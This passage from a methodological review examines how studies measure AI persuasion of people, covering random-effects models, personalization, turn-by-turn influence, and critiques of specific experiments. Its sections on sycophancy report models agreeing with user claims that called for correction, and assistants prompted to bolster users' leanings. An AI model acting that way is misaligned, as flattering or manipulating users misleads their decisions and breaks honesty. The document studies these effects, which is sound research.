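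Hackenburg and colleagues used crossed random effects to compare AI with expert humans, in the study that supplied the 0.7-point spread between persuaders described in the first section. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 users. In the first three, someone tried to persuade users of one of ten positions on British policy, and users rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders came from five classes:

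- **Random laypeople** were ordinary online workers.
- **Selected laypeople** had won a four-round online persuasion tournament.
- **Elite debaters** had competed at world championships. They each had about five practice conversations and could win cash bonuses of £1,000.
- **Coached elite debaters** also had a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what it would have said at key moments.
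- **Professional canvassers** came from a British fundraising firm and had a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them.

The AI moved users 13.9 points more than the active control did. It beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points, the canvassers by 5.9, the coached debaters by 4.1 and the less effective of the two lay classes by about 9.

In the fourth experiment, users could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or the control AI. Relative to the control, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage isn't limited to people's answers on rating scales, though giving away part of a small bonus is an easy decision.

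The experiments were single-blind, so users weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers didn't ask users to guess, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. But the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. Many users must have suspected which one they were talking to, and the AI's lead includes any effect of that suspicion.

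Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each user a kind of persuader, but some users assigned to a human never met one because none was free. The researchers found that this didn't change the AI's lead. Of the users who did meet their partner, 3.5% to 5% dropped out before the final measurement. In the first two experiments, fewer dropped out in the AI and control groups. The AI still led under pessimistic assumptions about the people who had left.

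For the first three experiments, they used this regression, in which the persuadee is the user:

`post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)`

The mixed-effects regression predicts the second rating from the first, the policy issue, the kind of persuader or control (`group`) and the number of conversations the user had already had (`attempt`). Its two random intercepts are crossed because persuaders talked with many users and users could return for more conversations. The first three experiments contained about 16,100 conversations, an average of at least 2.3 per user.

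The user intercept differs somewhat from the user effect in the invented example because it applies to every conversation, including the non-political ones in the control group. Someone who always gives a higher rating the second time will have a high intercept even if no argument affects them. Measuring persuadability itself would require a regression that lets the difference between persuasive and control conversations vary by user, and enough users who had both kinds of conversation.

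It is also unclear what counts as one AI persuader, because the article's main text doesn't explain how the regression labels the AI models. The researchers used six models across the four experiments: two versions of Claude Opus, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every AI conversation had its own label, the uncertainty estimate for the AI's lead would leave out differences between models, and the result would apply only to these six. If all the models shared a label, the regression couldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of that single "persuader".

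Giving each model its own label, which would be the most natural choice, also has a weakness. The regression estimates a single variance for all persuaders, and because there are far more humans than models, the humans would largely determine it. Suppose the estimated standard deviation is 0.7 points, but the true figure for models is 2. With four models, their estimated contribution to the standard error would be 0.7 / √4 = 0.35 points instead of 1. Correcting this would probably not eliminate a lead of 4 to 6 points, but it would noticeably widen the interval around it. The analysis code is public, and anyone who wants to apply the results to AI in general should check how it labels the models.

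Claude Opus 4.6 was the only AI persuader in the fourth experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues describe it as consistently the best model in their earlier experiments, so the 14.7-pence advantage over canvassers was measured with only one strong model.

### Did any individual beat the AI?

The class averages don't show whether some exceptional person could match the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effects of 318 persuaders: 132 random laypeople, 87 selected laypeople, 56 elite debaters and 43 coached ones. The project had only 295 human persuaders, so some people must be counted twice, most likely debaters who took part both before and after coaching. The researchers conclude that no individual was more persuasive than the AI.

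An estimate for one person rests on few conversations. The 56 elite debaters had 1,030 between them, or about 18 each. If single conversations vary as much as in the invented example, the average over 18 has a variance of 396 / 18 = 22, and a standard error of 4.7 points. A mixed-effects regression allows for this through shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate towards the class average. The share of a person's departure from the average that survives is:

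**variance between persuaders / (variance between persuaders + variance of one conversation / conversations)**

With a spread of 0.7 points, the variance between persuaders is about 0.5, and the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 22), or about 2%. A debater whose users moved 10 points further than the class average would get an estimate only 0.2 points above it. After so much shrinkage, no debater could come close to an AI 6 points ahead of the class. The shrunken estimates follow from the finding that persuaders in the same class hardly differ, so the claim about individuals depends on how well the study established that finding.

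The regression's estimate of zero spread among the elite debaters doesn't very firmly establish that they didn't differ. The regression estimates the spread by comparing the variance of the debaters' averages with the variance that noise alone would produce. If noise alone should produce a variance of 22 and the averages have a variance of 20, the difference is −2. A variance can't be negative, so the software reports zero and warns of a singular fit, as it did for the elite debaters. But under the invented noise, 56 debaters with a true standard deviation of 2 points would also produce an estimate of zero about one time in five.

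Whether the spread is 0.7 or 2 matters most for the coached debaters. The AI's lead of 4.1 points over them is almost six standard deviations if the spread is 0.7, so probably none of them would match it. If the spread is 2, the lead is about two standard deviations, and roughly one coached debater in 50 would be at least as persuasive as the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the estimates without shrinkage and ran a one-sided test for each persuader. Unshrunken estimates tend to exaggerate the differences between persuaders. With a standard error of 4.7 points, a debater who is really 6 points less persuasive than the AI has about a 10% chance of appearing to beat it. If all 56 debaters were that much less persuasive, five or six would appear to beat the AI by luck, so a test has to check whether anyone beat it by more than luck would explain. For a single debater, that would take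 a margin of nearly 8 points. The test could detect someone far more persuasive than the AI but would probably miss someone slightly better. The results are convincing evidence that the AI beats each class of persuader on average, but weaker evidence that no individual in those classes could match it.

### What the missing pairing term hides

The regression has no term for the pairing of persuader and user. This is understandable for human persuaders, because a user who came back would rarely meet the same person again. Any rapport or friction between the two becomes part of the noise, as when the 16 and the 320 merged into 336. Randomization still keeps the comparison between AI and humans fair. But the small spread between persuaders doesn't mean that pairings don't matter, because a debater who is excellent with half the users and poor with the other half would look average.

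Omitting the pairing term has a different consequence for conversations with AI. A few models had thousands of conversations, and users could return, so some users probably talked with the same model more than once. Those conversations would resemble each other because of both the user and the pairing. Without a separate term for the pairing, the regression would count part of its effect as the user's.

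The same repeats would also let the researchers estimate the pairing variance. They could add `(1 | persuader:persuadee)` to the regression and fit it to the AI conversations alone, with each model as a separate persuader. As in the invented example, they would need thousands of returning users to tell a modest pairing variance from zero.

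## Testing whether the effect depends on the user

A large pairing variance wouldn't explain why particular users and models produce more movement together. In the first section's table, model P's lead over model Q was 8 points with Ana but only 4 with Ben. Ana may know less about the issue than Ben, and P may have a bigger lead among people who know little. Ana's messages may have revealed that she worries about small businesses, and P may have tailored its arguments to that. Or P may suit Ana for reasons that nobody measured.

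Researchers call all of these an interaction, but each takes a different design to detect:

| What happens | Question | Design that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator changes the effect | Is P's lead over Q larger among people who know little? | Measure knowledge before the conversation, then assign P or Q at random |
| The model adapts to the user | Does P write different things to different people? | Send P the same message with different information about the user, and compare the replies |
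| The pairing has an effect of its own | Does Ana keep moving unusually far with P? | Have the same users talk with the same models more than once |

Adaptation by the model, an effect that depends on the user's knowledge, and pairing variance can each occur without the others. A model may adapt its replies to every user without increasing its effect, and readers' knowledge may change the effect of a leaflet that is the same for all of them. If a regression includes an interaction between model and knowledge, the pairing variance no longer contains the part of Ana's extra movement that her knowledge predicts.

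### Points, ratios and ceilings

Whether Ana and Ben show an interaction depends on whether we subtract or divide. Subtracting gives P a lead of 12 - 4 = 8 points for Ana and 6 - 2 = 4 points for Ben, which is an interaction. Dividing gives 12 / 4 = 3 for Ana and 6 / 2 = 3 for Ben, so both users move three times as far with P and there is no interaction.

Both calculations are correct. A campaign that wants the largest total shift in opinion should subtract, because switching from Q to P produces a larger gain with people like Ana. A psychologist who thinks Ana simply responds twice as strongly as Ben to any argument should divide. But ratios only make sense if zero means no effect. If 2 points of every shift are drift that would have happened without a conversation, the true effects of P and Q are 10 and 2 points for Ana, and 4 and 0 for Ben. The difference between P and Q is still 8 points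 for Ana and 4 for Ben, but the ratio is now 5 for Ana and undefined for Ben.

Yes-or-no outcomes raise the same problem. A chatbot might increase support for a policy from 50% to 60% in one group and from 90% to 93.1% in another. The effect is 10 percentage points in the first group and about 3 in the second, but in both groups the chatbot multiplies the odds of support (the share who say yes divided by the share who say no) by 1.5.

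A reversal between users is more robust to the choice of scale than a difference in size. If Ana moved further with P and Ben moved further with Q, that pattern would hold whether the researcher compared the models by subtracting or dividing. When users differ only in the size of the effect, researchers should name the scale before they see the data and also report the result on a second scale.

Rating scales also have a ceiling. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans shrank as users' initial agreement with the position rose, from 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement to 3.7 points at the 75th. They note that this may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to change.

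A simple example shows how much a user's room to move up the scale could matter. Suppose the AI always closes 20% of the distance between a user's rating and 100, and a human always closes 10%. A user who starts at 30 moves 14 points with the AI and 7 with the human, so the AI leads by 7. A user who starts at 70 moves 6 points and 3, so the AI leads by 3. The first lead is 2.3 times the second, about the same ratio as 8.7 to 3.7, though neither user is more open to AI than the other. The starting points are invented, so the match shows only that a ceiling could produce the whole pattern.

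Researchers can check this by also reporting the lead as a share of the remaining distance. They can also randomly assign some users a more extreme version of the statement, which gives the same kind of person more room to move. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation here, because it affects users with the same first rating equally whether they talk with an AI or a human.

People who initially disagree with an AI can seem more open to its advice simply because they have more room to move towards it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and rank them again. People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it. But someone who already shared that ranking couldn't move any closer, and any change by someone who started with the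 reverse ranking would bring them closer. Re-ranking the stocks at random would produce the same pattern, so the study would need a group that ranked them twice without advice to show how much the AI added.

### Testing many moderators

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 user characteristics moderated the AI's lead. If none did and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/14, the next with 0.05 × 2/14, and so on. The largest p-value below its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones.

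Initial agreement and knowledge of the issue were the two moderators that passed. For knowledge, the lead was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable users and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. A ceiling effect could explain this difference only if more knowledgeable users also tended to agree more at the start. A regression containing both moderators would test this explanation.

The other twelve may still matter, because interactions are hard to detect. If a characteristic divides users into two equal halves, the difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect, because each half contains only half the people and the researcher subtracts one noisy estimate from another. Detecting a difference half as large as the overall effect therefore takes about 16 times as many users as detecting the overall effect.

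The researchers also divided users into 49 subgroups along 14 prespecified lines. The AI's lead was significant in 45 of them, where it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This is good evidence that the lead is widespread. The other four subgroups may not be exceptions, since a small subgroup can miss significance even if its members respond like everyone else. Showing that two subgroups differ requires testing the difference between them.

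A moderator predicts where an effect will be larger without showing what makes it larger. Knowledgeable users may also be older or more interested in politics, and either could explain their smaller response. To find out whether knowledge itself reduces the effect, researchers could teach a randomly chosen half of the users about the issue before the conversation.

### Who was persuaded?

Identifying persuadable users requires testing moderators, because a user's large shift may reflect how the AI argued rather than how persuadable the user is. In the stock experiment, half of the participants had an AI that framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. Of these 120 people, 71 changed their ranking, compared with 42 of the 120 whose AI didn't do this.

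Personalization caused 29 people to change their rankings, if we ignore chance differences between the groups and assume that it never led anyone to keep a ranking they would otherwise have changed. The other 42 would have changed anyway. If personalization did lead some people to keep their ranking, then it caused more than 29 to change, and the number could be as high as 71. We can't tell from a person's two rankings whether personalization caused them to change or keep their ranking, because each person experienced only one version of the AI.

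Comparing the spread of outcomes between groups adds a little. If a conversation moved everyone by the same amount, it would raise the average rating above the control group's but leave the variance unchanged. In general:

**variance with AI = control variance + variance of effects + 2 × covariance of effects with control ratings**

A user's effect is their final rating with the AI minus the rating they would have given without it. If the variance of final ratings clearly differs between the groups, the effect can't be the same for everyone. But equal variances don't show that the effect is uniform. Suppose ratings without the AI have a variance of 400, and effects have a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 points. If people who would have given lower ratings tend to move up more, the covariance between those ratings and the effects might be −50. The variance with the AI would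 then be 400 + 100 + 2(−50) = 400.

The standard deviation of the effects must also lie between the difference and the sum of the two groups' standard deviations. If the control ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the ratings with AI have one of 22, the standard deviation of the effects is between 2 and 42 points. The effect therefore can't be the same for every user, but this range is too wide to show how much it varies.

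Extra spread may also come from chance differences between conversations, which only repeated conversations can separate from lasting differences between users.

### Personalization and extra information

A model that receives data about a user may become more persuasive because its arguments fit that person. It may also become more persuasive because the prompt tells it to think about its audience, or because specific examples work better than vague ones, whoever they describe. Researchers can separate these explanations by comparing replies tailored to this user, to a different user and to nobody. These are invented average shifts:

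| Replies tailored to | Model receives | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| This user | The user's profile and an instruction to use it | 10 |
| A different user | Another person's profile and the same instruction | 8 |
| Nobody | Neither | 7 |

Personalization adds 3 points in total. One point comes with any profile and instruction, and the other 2 require the user's own profile. Without the last row, a researcher couldn't tell whether those 2 points arose because the matching profile helped or because the mismatched one hurt. If the different user's profile had produced 5 points instead of 8, tailoring to the wrong user would have been worse than not tailoring at all.

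Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used these three conditions for short donation appeals. In two experiments, each participant read six social media posts, half by GPT-4.5 and half by people, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities. The mismatched posts addressed people with the opposite traits to the participant's, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

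In the first experiment, matched posts did not raise significantly more in donations than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised the least. In the second, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Mismatching seemed to reduce donations in the first experiment, while matching seemed to increase them in the second. GPT-4.5's posts were the same both times, so the change must come from the new participants, the new human writers or chance. The shared bonus also makes it harder to distinguish a penalty from a benefit, because money that people withhold from a mismatched post can go to the others.

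The "nobody" condition is harder to create in a conversation, because what users type gives the model information about them. Researchers can still control what information the model has beforehand. Rahman and colleagues kept the AI's recommendation, evidence and sequence of arguments the same and varied only the framing. Framing the arguments around the user's demographics and values roughly doubled the odds of greater movement towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's style to the user's personality had no reliable effect.

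This design makes it unlikely that the personalized AI just had better facts. But nobody got arguments framed around another person's values, so talking about values at all may have helped. The researchers had also chosen stocks that were about equally attractive, so a small change in how people saw them could change their ranking. The doubled odds therefore don't necessarily reflect a large change of mind.

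An instruction to use personal data can have an effect separate from the data's. In *Sensed but Not Told*, GPT-4 Turbo argued against the opinions of 24 people in virtual reality. In half of the conversations, it received their heart rate and pupil size and an instruction to infer their state and adapt to it. Their opinions moved 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale in these conversations than in the other half. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the data and the instruction, 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the data alone.

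The adaptation required both the heart-rate readings and the instruction, but the main experiment added or removed them together. The share of replies containing a question fell from 92% to 68%, and this more assertive style might persuade people whether or not it suits their heart rate. Giving the model another participant's readings with the same instruction would show whether the readings mattered.

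### Why estimates of personalization disagree

An early experiment suggested that personalization has a large effect on persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some opponents demographic data about the participant they were debating. GPT-4 with this data had 81.2% higher odds of increasing participants' agreement with its side than human opponents without it.

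That comparison changes both the opponent and the data. The odds were 48.7% higher when GPT-4 had the data than when it didn't, with a 95% interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but corrected the p-value to 0.07 in an *Author Correction* (2026). The result is therefore compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

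The 19-model experiments are much more precise. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalization. They put the user's initial rating and written reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal data, and used a second model with access to such data to pick the most persuasive reply. The effect without personalization was 8.5 points. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. All participants explained their views beforehand, so the explaining can't account for the difference.

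These results conflict less than the 81.2% figure makes it seem, because the corrected interval allows for a small benefit. If the benefit was larger in the debates, their format may be one reason. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, describes how people were randomly assigned a side to argue. Their messages therefore revealed little about what they believed, and a profile could supply information that the debate didn't. Users in the 19-model experiments discussed their own views, so even an unpersonalized model had plenty to respond to.

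The difference in models may be another reason. The debates used a 2023 version of GPT-4, whereas the later experiments included newer models that may have argued so well with everyone that a user profile added little. Testing both generations of model in both formats, with and without the same profile data, would separate these explanations.

### When the model agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a form of adaptation that doesn't require a profile of the user. A sycophantic model tends to agree with what the user has said, so people with opposing views get different arguments from the same model. Sycophancy is therefore a model behaviour that depends on the user's input.

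Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, isolated the model's behavior from the user's by giving 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each containing a claim, and varying the text that came before. A profile of the fictional person behind the message increased inappropriate agreement (agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt) by 6.97 percentage points. A different person's profile changed it very little, so adding text about a user doesn't by itself explain the increase. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. No real users took part, so the experiment shows that the models adapt to the user's profile, but not whether their agreement changes anyone's mind.

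Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured the effect on people. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning. Each person then made three or four decisions without a chat, three or four after a chat with an ordinary assistant, and three or four after a chat with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The gap in the table is the difference between the average choices of people with opposite leanings, in standard deviations:

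| | No chat | Baseline chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Most of the baseline assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning, yet the chat narrowed the gap between users by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chat to widen the gap. Greater sycophancy widened the gap compared with the baseline chat, but it still wasn't significantly different from the gap without a chat (the difference was 0.03).

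The baseline chat had opposite effects on users depending on which option they leaned towards. People leaning towards the higher option ended up 0.11 standard deviations lower than they would have without a chat, and people leaning towards the lower option ended up 0.10 higher. These effects almost cancel, so an average over all users would have missed them.

How much the gap narrows still depends on the scale used for answers. Three of the 30 tasks offered only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of how certain people were, the estimated narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. Confusion could also narrow the gap, because people who answer at random give similar answers on average whatever their leaning. But confusion wouldn't make people more accurate, and the baseline chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with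 a correct answer.

The difference between the two chats is an effect of the whole prompt, not necessarily of agreement alone, because the more sycophantic assistant also gave fewer facts and fewer correct answers. The experiment also had no assistant that ignored the user's leaning. The chat as a whole brought people closer together, but a balanced assistant might have narrowed the gap further, so the baseline sycophancy could have limited the improvement.

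People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users expect sycophancy and allow for it. But this was one of at least three comparisons by AI use, and those for personal advice and for work had p-values of 0.41 and 0.16. With three tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction would require the smallest p-value to be below about 0.017, so the difference between weekly users and others may be due to chance.

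## Measuring the user's influence on the model

If a user and a model disagree at the start of a chat and nearly agree at the end, the model may have persuaded the user, the user may have won concessions from the model, or both may have moved. Take an invented chat about a new tax. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the user starts at 30 and ends at 34, while the model's stated position starts at 70 and ends at 58. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24. The model closed 12 of those 16 points and the user closed 4, but two very different chats would have left the same gap:

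| | User | Model | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the model moves | 30 → 34 | 70 → 58 | 24 |
| Only the user moves | 30 → 46 | 70 → 70 | 24 |
| Only the model moves | 30 → 30 | 70 → 54 | 24 |

If a study only asks users how much they and the model agree at the end, researchers can't distinguish these chats. They also can't determine how strongly the model argued against the user, because a model that has dropped from 70 to 58 makes a weaker case than one still at 70.

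Recording both positions before and after the chat shows who moved, but not why. Some models may soften their position during a long chat whoever they are talking to. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) handles this in chats between models by comparing how a model changes with a given partner and how it changes with a copy of itself. In a study with people, a scripted user could ask the model questions without expressing a view. If the model drifts from 70 to 65 with the scripted user, the real user accounts for only 7 of the model's 12 points of movement. Interpreting the user's 4-point change requires a control group for the same reason.

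### Two linked equations

Psychologists who study couples, or parents and children, often use the actor–partner interdependence model, which predicts each party's final position from both starting positions:

**user's end = a₀ + a₁ × user's start + a₂ × model's start + user error**

**model's end = b₀ + b₁ × model's start + b₂ × user's start + model error**

The actor effects, a₁ and b₁, describe how strongly each party's own start predicts its end. The partner effects, a₂ and b₂, describe how strongly the other party's start predicts it. (In the social relations model, by contrast, "actor effect" meant a person's general persuadability.)

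The equations reproduce the chat about the tax if a₀ and b₀ are zero, a₁ is 0.9, a₂ is 0.1, b₁ is 0.7 and b₂ is 0.3. The user ends at 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34, and the model ends at 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58. Raising the model's start by 10 points would raise the user's end by 1 point, while raising the user's start by 10 would raise the model's end by 3.

Researchers can estimate a₂ only if the model's starting position varies. If the model always starts at 70, it adds 7 points to every user's final rating, and the data look the same as if a₂ were zero and a₀ were 7.

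Many studies have the model argue against whatever the user believes, which is no better. If the model's start is always 100 minus the user's, the first equation becomes:

**user's end = 0.9 × start + 0.1 × (100 − start) = 10 + 0.8 × start**

Regression to the mean gives the same line when the average rating is 50 and the correlation between the two ratings is 0.8. A user who starts at 30 ends at 34 either way, so the equation can't show whether the model had any influence.

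The researcher can fix this by having the model open at 20, 50 or 80, chosen at random regardless of the user's opinion. With the values above, users whose model opens at 80 will end 6 points higher on average than those whose model opens at 20. Including 50 lets the researcher check whether the effect is linear, which it might not be if an extreme opening puts some users off.

Researchers can't randomize what users believe, so b₂ is harder to interpret. Users who start at 30 may also know more about tax, and that knowledge, rather than their position, may move the model. To isolate the effect of the user's position, researchers can assign people a side to argue, as Salvi and colleagues did in their debates, or send the model scripted messages that differ only in the view they express.

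The two errors can be correlated because both parties took part in the same chat. In chats where both compromise more than usual, the user ends closer to the model than predicted and the model ends closer to the user, which makes the correlation negative. If a persuasive fact moves both in the same direction, the correlation will be positive. The software has to allow for either sign. A regression that gives each chat a single random intercept can't represent a negative correlation.

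A shared topic can also make it look as if the user influenced the model. Suppose users start at about 80 on free school meals and 20 on selling location data, and the model, because of its training, always ends at 75 on the first and 25 on the second. Across the two topics, the user's start predicts the model's end almost perfectly, even if nothing users write affects the model. Comparing only chats on the same topic removes this pattern.

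Another check is to pair each speaker with somebody else's partner. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) does this for games in which one player describes an object for the other to identify. Over 30 rounds, the share of turns with shared wording rose from about 0.10 to 0.30 in real human pairs and stayed near zero in artificial pairs. For AI agents, it was at least 0.95 in both real and artificial pairs. The agents' wording overlapped because they were similar players doing the same task, so the overlap isn't evidence that they adapted to each other.

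### A study that measured both sides

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 266 American participants one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. The other two groups debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. One used a standard version, and the other used a personalized version that was given the user's demographics, attitudes, initial rating and written reasons.

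Users rated their agreement before and after on a nine-point scale, which the researchers reduced to five points. They set the model's starting position by telling it to strongly agree or strongly disagree, whichever opposed the user. At the end they asked the model for its own rating. These are the average results, with change counted in either direction:

| Group | People | User's change | Model's change | Gap before | Gap after |
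|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 83 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalized chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

(The groups add up to 249, although the paper gives the final sample as 259.)

Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted while the model's answers changed substantially. Users' ratings changed 0.12 points more with the standard chatbot than with the fixed statement, and 0.18 points more with the personalized chatbot than with the fixed statement, but neither difference was significant.

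But these averages ignore direction. A one-point move towards the model and a one-point move away both count as a change of 1. The gaps show the average direction. With the standard chatbot, the gap closed by 1.75 points and the model moved 1.19, so users must have moved at least 0.56 points towards it on average. With the fixed statement, which couldn't move, the gap grew slightly, so users came no closer to it on average.

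The difference of nearly 0.6 points has a standard error of about 0.2, so it is probably not due to chance. The same subtraction gives at least 0.41 points for the personalized chatbot, which is weaker evidence. The study's data therefore suggest that the debates did persuade people. In the group with the fixed statement, changes in opposite directions cancelled out, but their average size was still 0.75.

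The model still moved about twice as far towards the user as the average user moved towards the model, but the two measures aren't really comparable. GPT-4o's system prompt gave it explicit permission to change its position ("you may evolve your stance based on compelling points the user raises"). The model also started at the end of the scale, so any chance variation in its final rating could only count as movement towards the user.

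The researchers also measured the model's starting and final positions in different ways. They checked that its opening arguments took the correct side, which doesn't establish that the model would have rated itself at the extreme. Its final self-rating matched the majority view of two human raters and GPT-4.1 in only 66% of 50 cases. The zero in the table describes a fixed text, so it isn't a baseline for how GPT-4o behaves when nobody argues with it.

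Researchers could fix much of this with existing data. Users wrote down their opinions before and after the conversation, and the model wrote an opening and a closing argument. Raters could score all four texts on one scale without knowing who wrote them or when. A baseline for the model would require new chats but no new participants. Researchers could ask GPT-4o for a rating straight after its opening statement and again after a chat with a scripted, neutral user.

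Jiang and colleagues also report that both sides moved more with personalization. The personalized model moved 0.29 points further than the standard one, but the 95% margin of error is about 0.34. If the difference is real, it may be because the personalized model received the user's opinion and reasons before the debate and could use them to select what to concede.

### Following positions turn by turn

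Measurements taken only at the start and end can't show whether the model conceded before or after the user did. Jiang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 label whether each party's position changed between one message and the next. Changes became rarer as the debates went on, and this decline was slightly faster for users than for the model. But only long debates have late turns, and the people who keep debating may be the most stubborn.

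Lagged models use the order of events directly:

**user's next rating = a₀ + a₁ × user's last rating + a₂ × model's last position + error**

A matching equation predicts the model's next position. If a₂ is positive, then after the model takes a higher position, users tend to give higher ratings than their own last rating would predict.

This can happen without any influence from the model. Suppose each user has a stable level of agreement that never changes, with a variance of 300 across users. Their ratings wobble around that level with a variance of 100. The model has a profile of each user and matches the user's stable level from its first message, with the same amount of wobble. Nobody persuades anybody, but the lagged equation gives:

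**a₂ = 300 / (300 + 300 + 100) = 0.43**

The model's position predicts the user's next rating because, like a single rating, it is a noisy measure of the user's stable level, and two noisy measures predict better than one. The researcher would conclude that each extra point in the model's position raises the user's next rating by 0.43 points, when the true effect is zero.

The analysis therefore has to remove stable differences between users first. The random intercept cross-lagged panel model estimates a stable level for each party in each chat and relates only the departures from those levels to each other. *umx version 4.5* (2025), a guide to statistical software that includes the method, explains that without these intercepts, differences between people bias the lagged effects. With the intercepts included, a₂ in the example would fall to zero.

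The method needs at least three measurements of each party. Subtracting each user's average rating is simpler, but it creates a false correlation between the user's ratings because each rating is included in the average subtracted from it. With four ratings per user, unrelated fluctuations end up correlated at −1/3.

Trends can also be mistaken for influence. If users drift up from 30 while the model drifts down from 70, low model positions will tend to precede high user ratings, as if the model were pushing users away from its position. Estimating a separate average position for each turn removes a trend that all the chats share.

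A lagged association that survives these corrections shows that a change in one party tends to come before a change in the other, but it doesn't prove that the first caused the second. For example, a user who privately begins to doubt may write a gentler message, which leads the model to soften, and then give a different rating one turn later. The model's change is recorded first even though the user's doubt caused both changes, which is the same problem that conversation histories pose.

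The user's influence on the model is easier to test than the model's influence on the user, because a researcher can rerun a model from the same point in a conversation but can't do this with a person. The researcher can take a saved chat, change one user message and let the model reply again to see how that message affects the position the model takes in its next reply.

Turn-by-turn methods can also measure influence on wording, which requires no ratings. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT logs in eight languages. The measure is how much more often one party uses a kind of word when the other has just used it, compared with how often they use it anyway:

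**convergence = P(reply uses it, given that the last message did) − P(reply uses it)**

For common nouns in English chats, ChatGPT scored 0.44 for following users, and users scored 0.14 for following ChatGPT. Humans talking to each other scored 0.10 to 0.13. For function words such as pronouns and articles, ChatGPT scored 0.07 and users 0.04.

The noun scores probably exaggerate how much the model imitates users, because users usually choose the topic, and a reply to a question about a recipe can hardly avoid the word "recipe". The function-word scores are better evidence because they depend less on the topic, and on these the model's score is only about twice the users'. Neither result shows that anyone's opinion changed.

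Researchers who use a language model to calculate the measure should check the result with a second model. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) estimates how well each speaker's words predict the other's. One apparent effect, which depended on the type of listener, was significant with the first scoring model (p = 0.032) but not with two others (p = 0.836 and 0.544).

### Asking for a rating after every message

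In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's views and asked them to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. In one group, 84 people discussed whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers sorted the sequences of ratings into two clusters. Ratings barely changed among the 44 people in one cluster, while those of the other 40 changed a lot early on and then drifted partly back. Ratings taken only before and after the conversation would not have shown this partial reversal.

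Moore and colleagues used k-means, which divides data into as many clusters as the researcher requests, even if people vary smoothly from stubborn to persuadable. The clusters therefore don't show that there are two kinds of people. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that overall movement largely determined the clusters. Some of the drift back may also be regression to the mean.

The study also includes a formula for how beliefs should change after each message. It represents a simulated person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, in which each belief has a probability and affects related ones. Believing that short videos reduce attention spans, for instance, makes it more likely that someone thinks social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate claims and scores each one for direction (from −1 to 1) and force. The force depends on the claim's relevance and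 on how well its style suits that person. For a claim that supports a belief:

**new odds = old odds × (1 + force × direction)**

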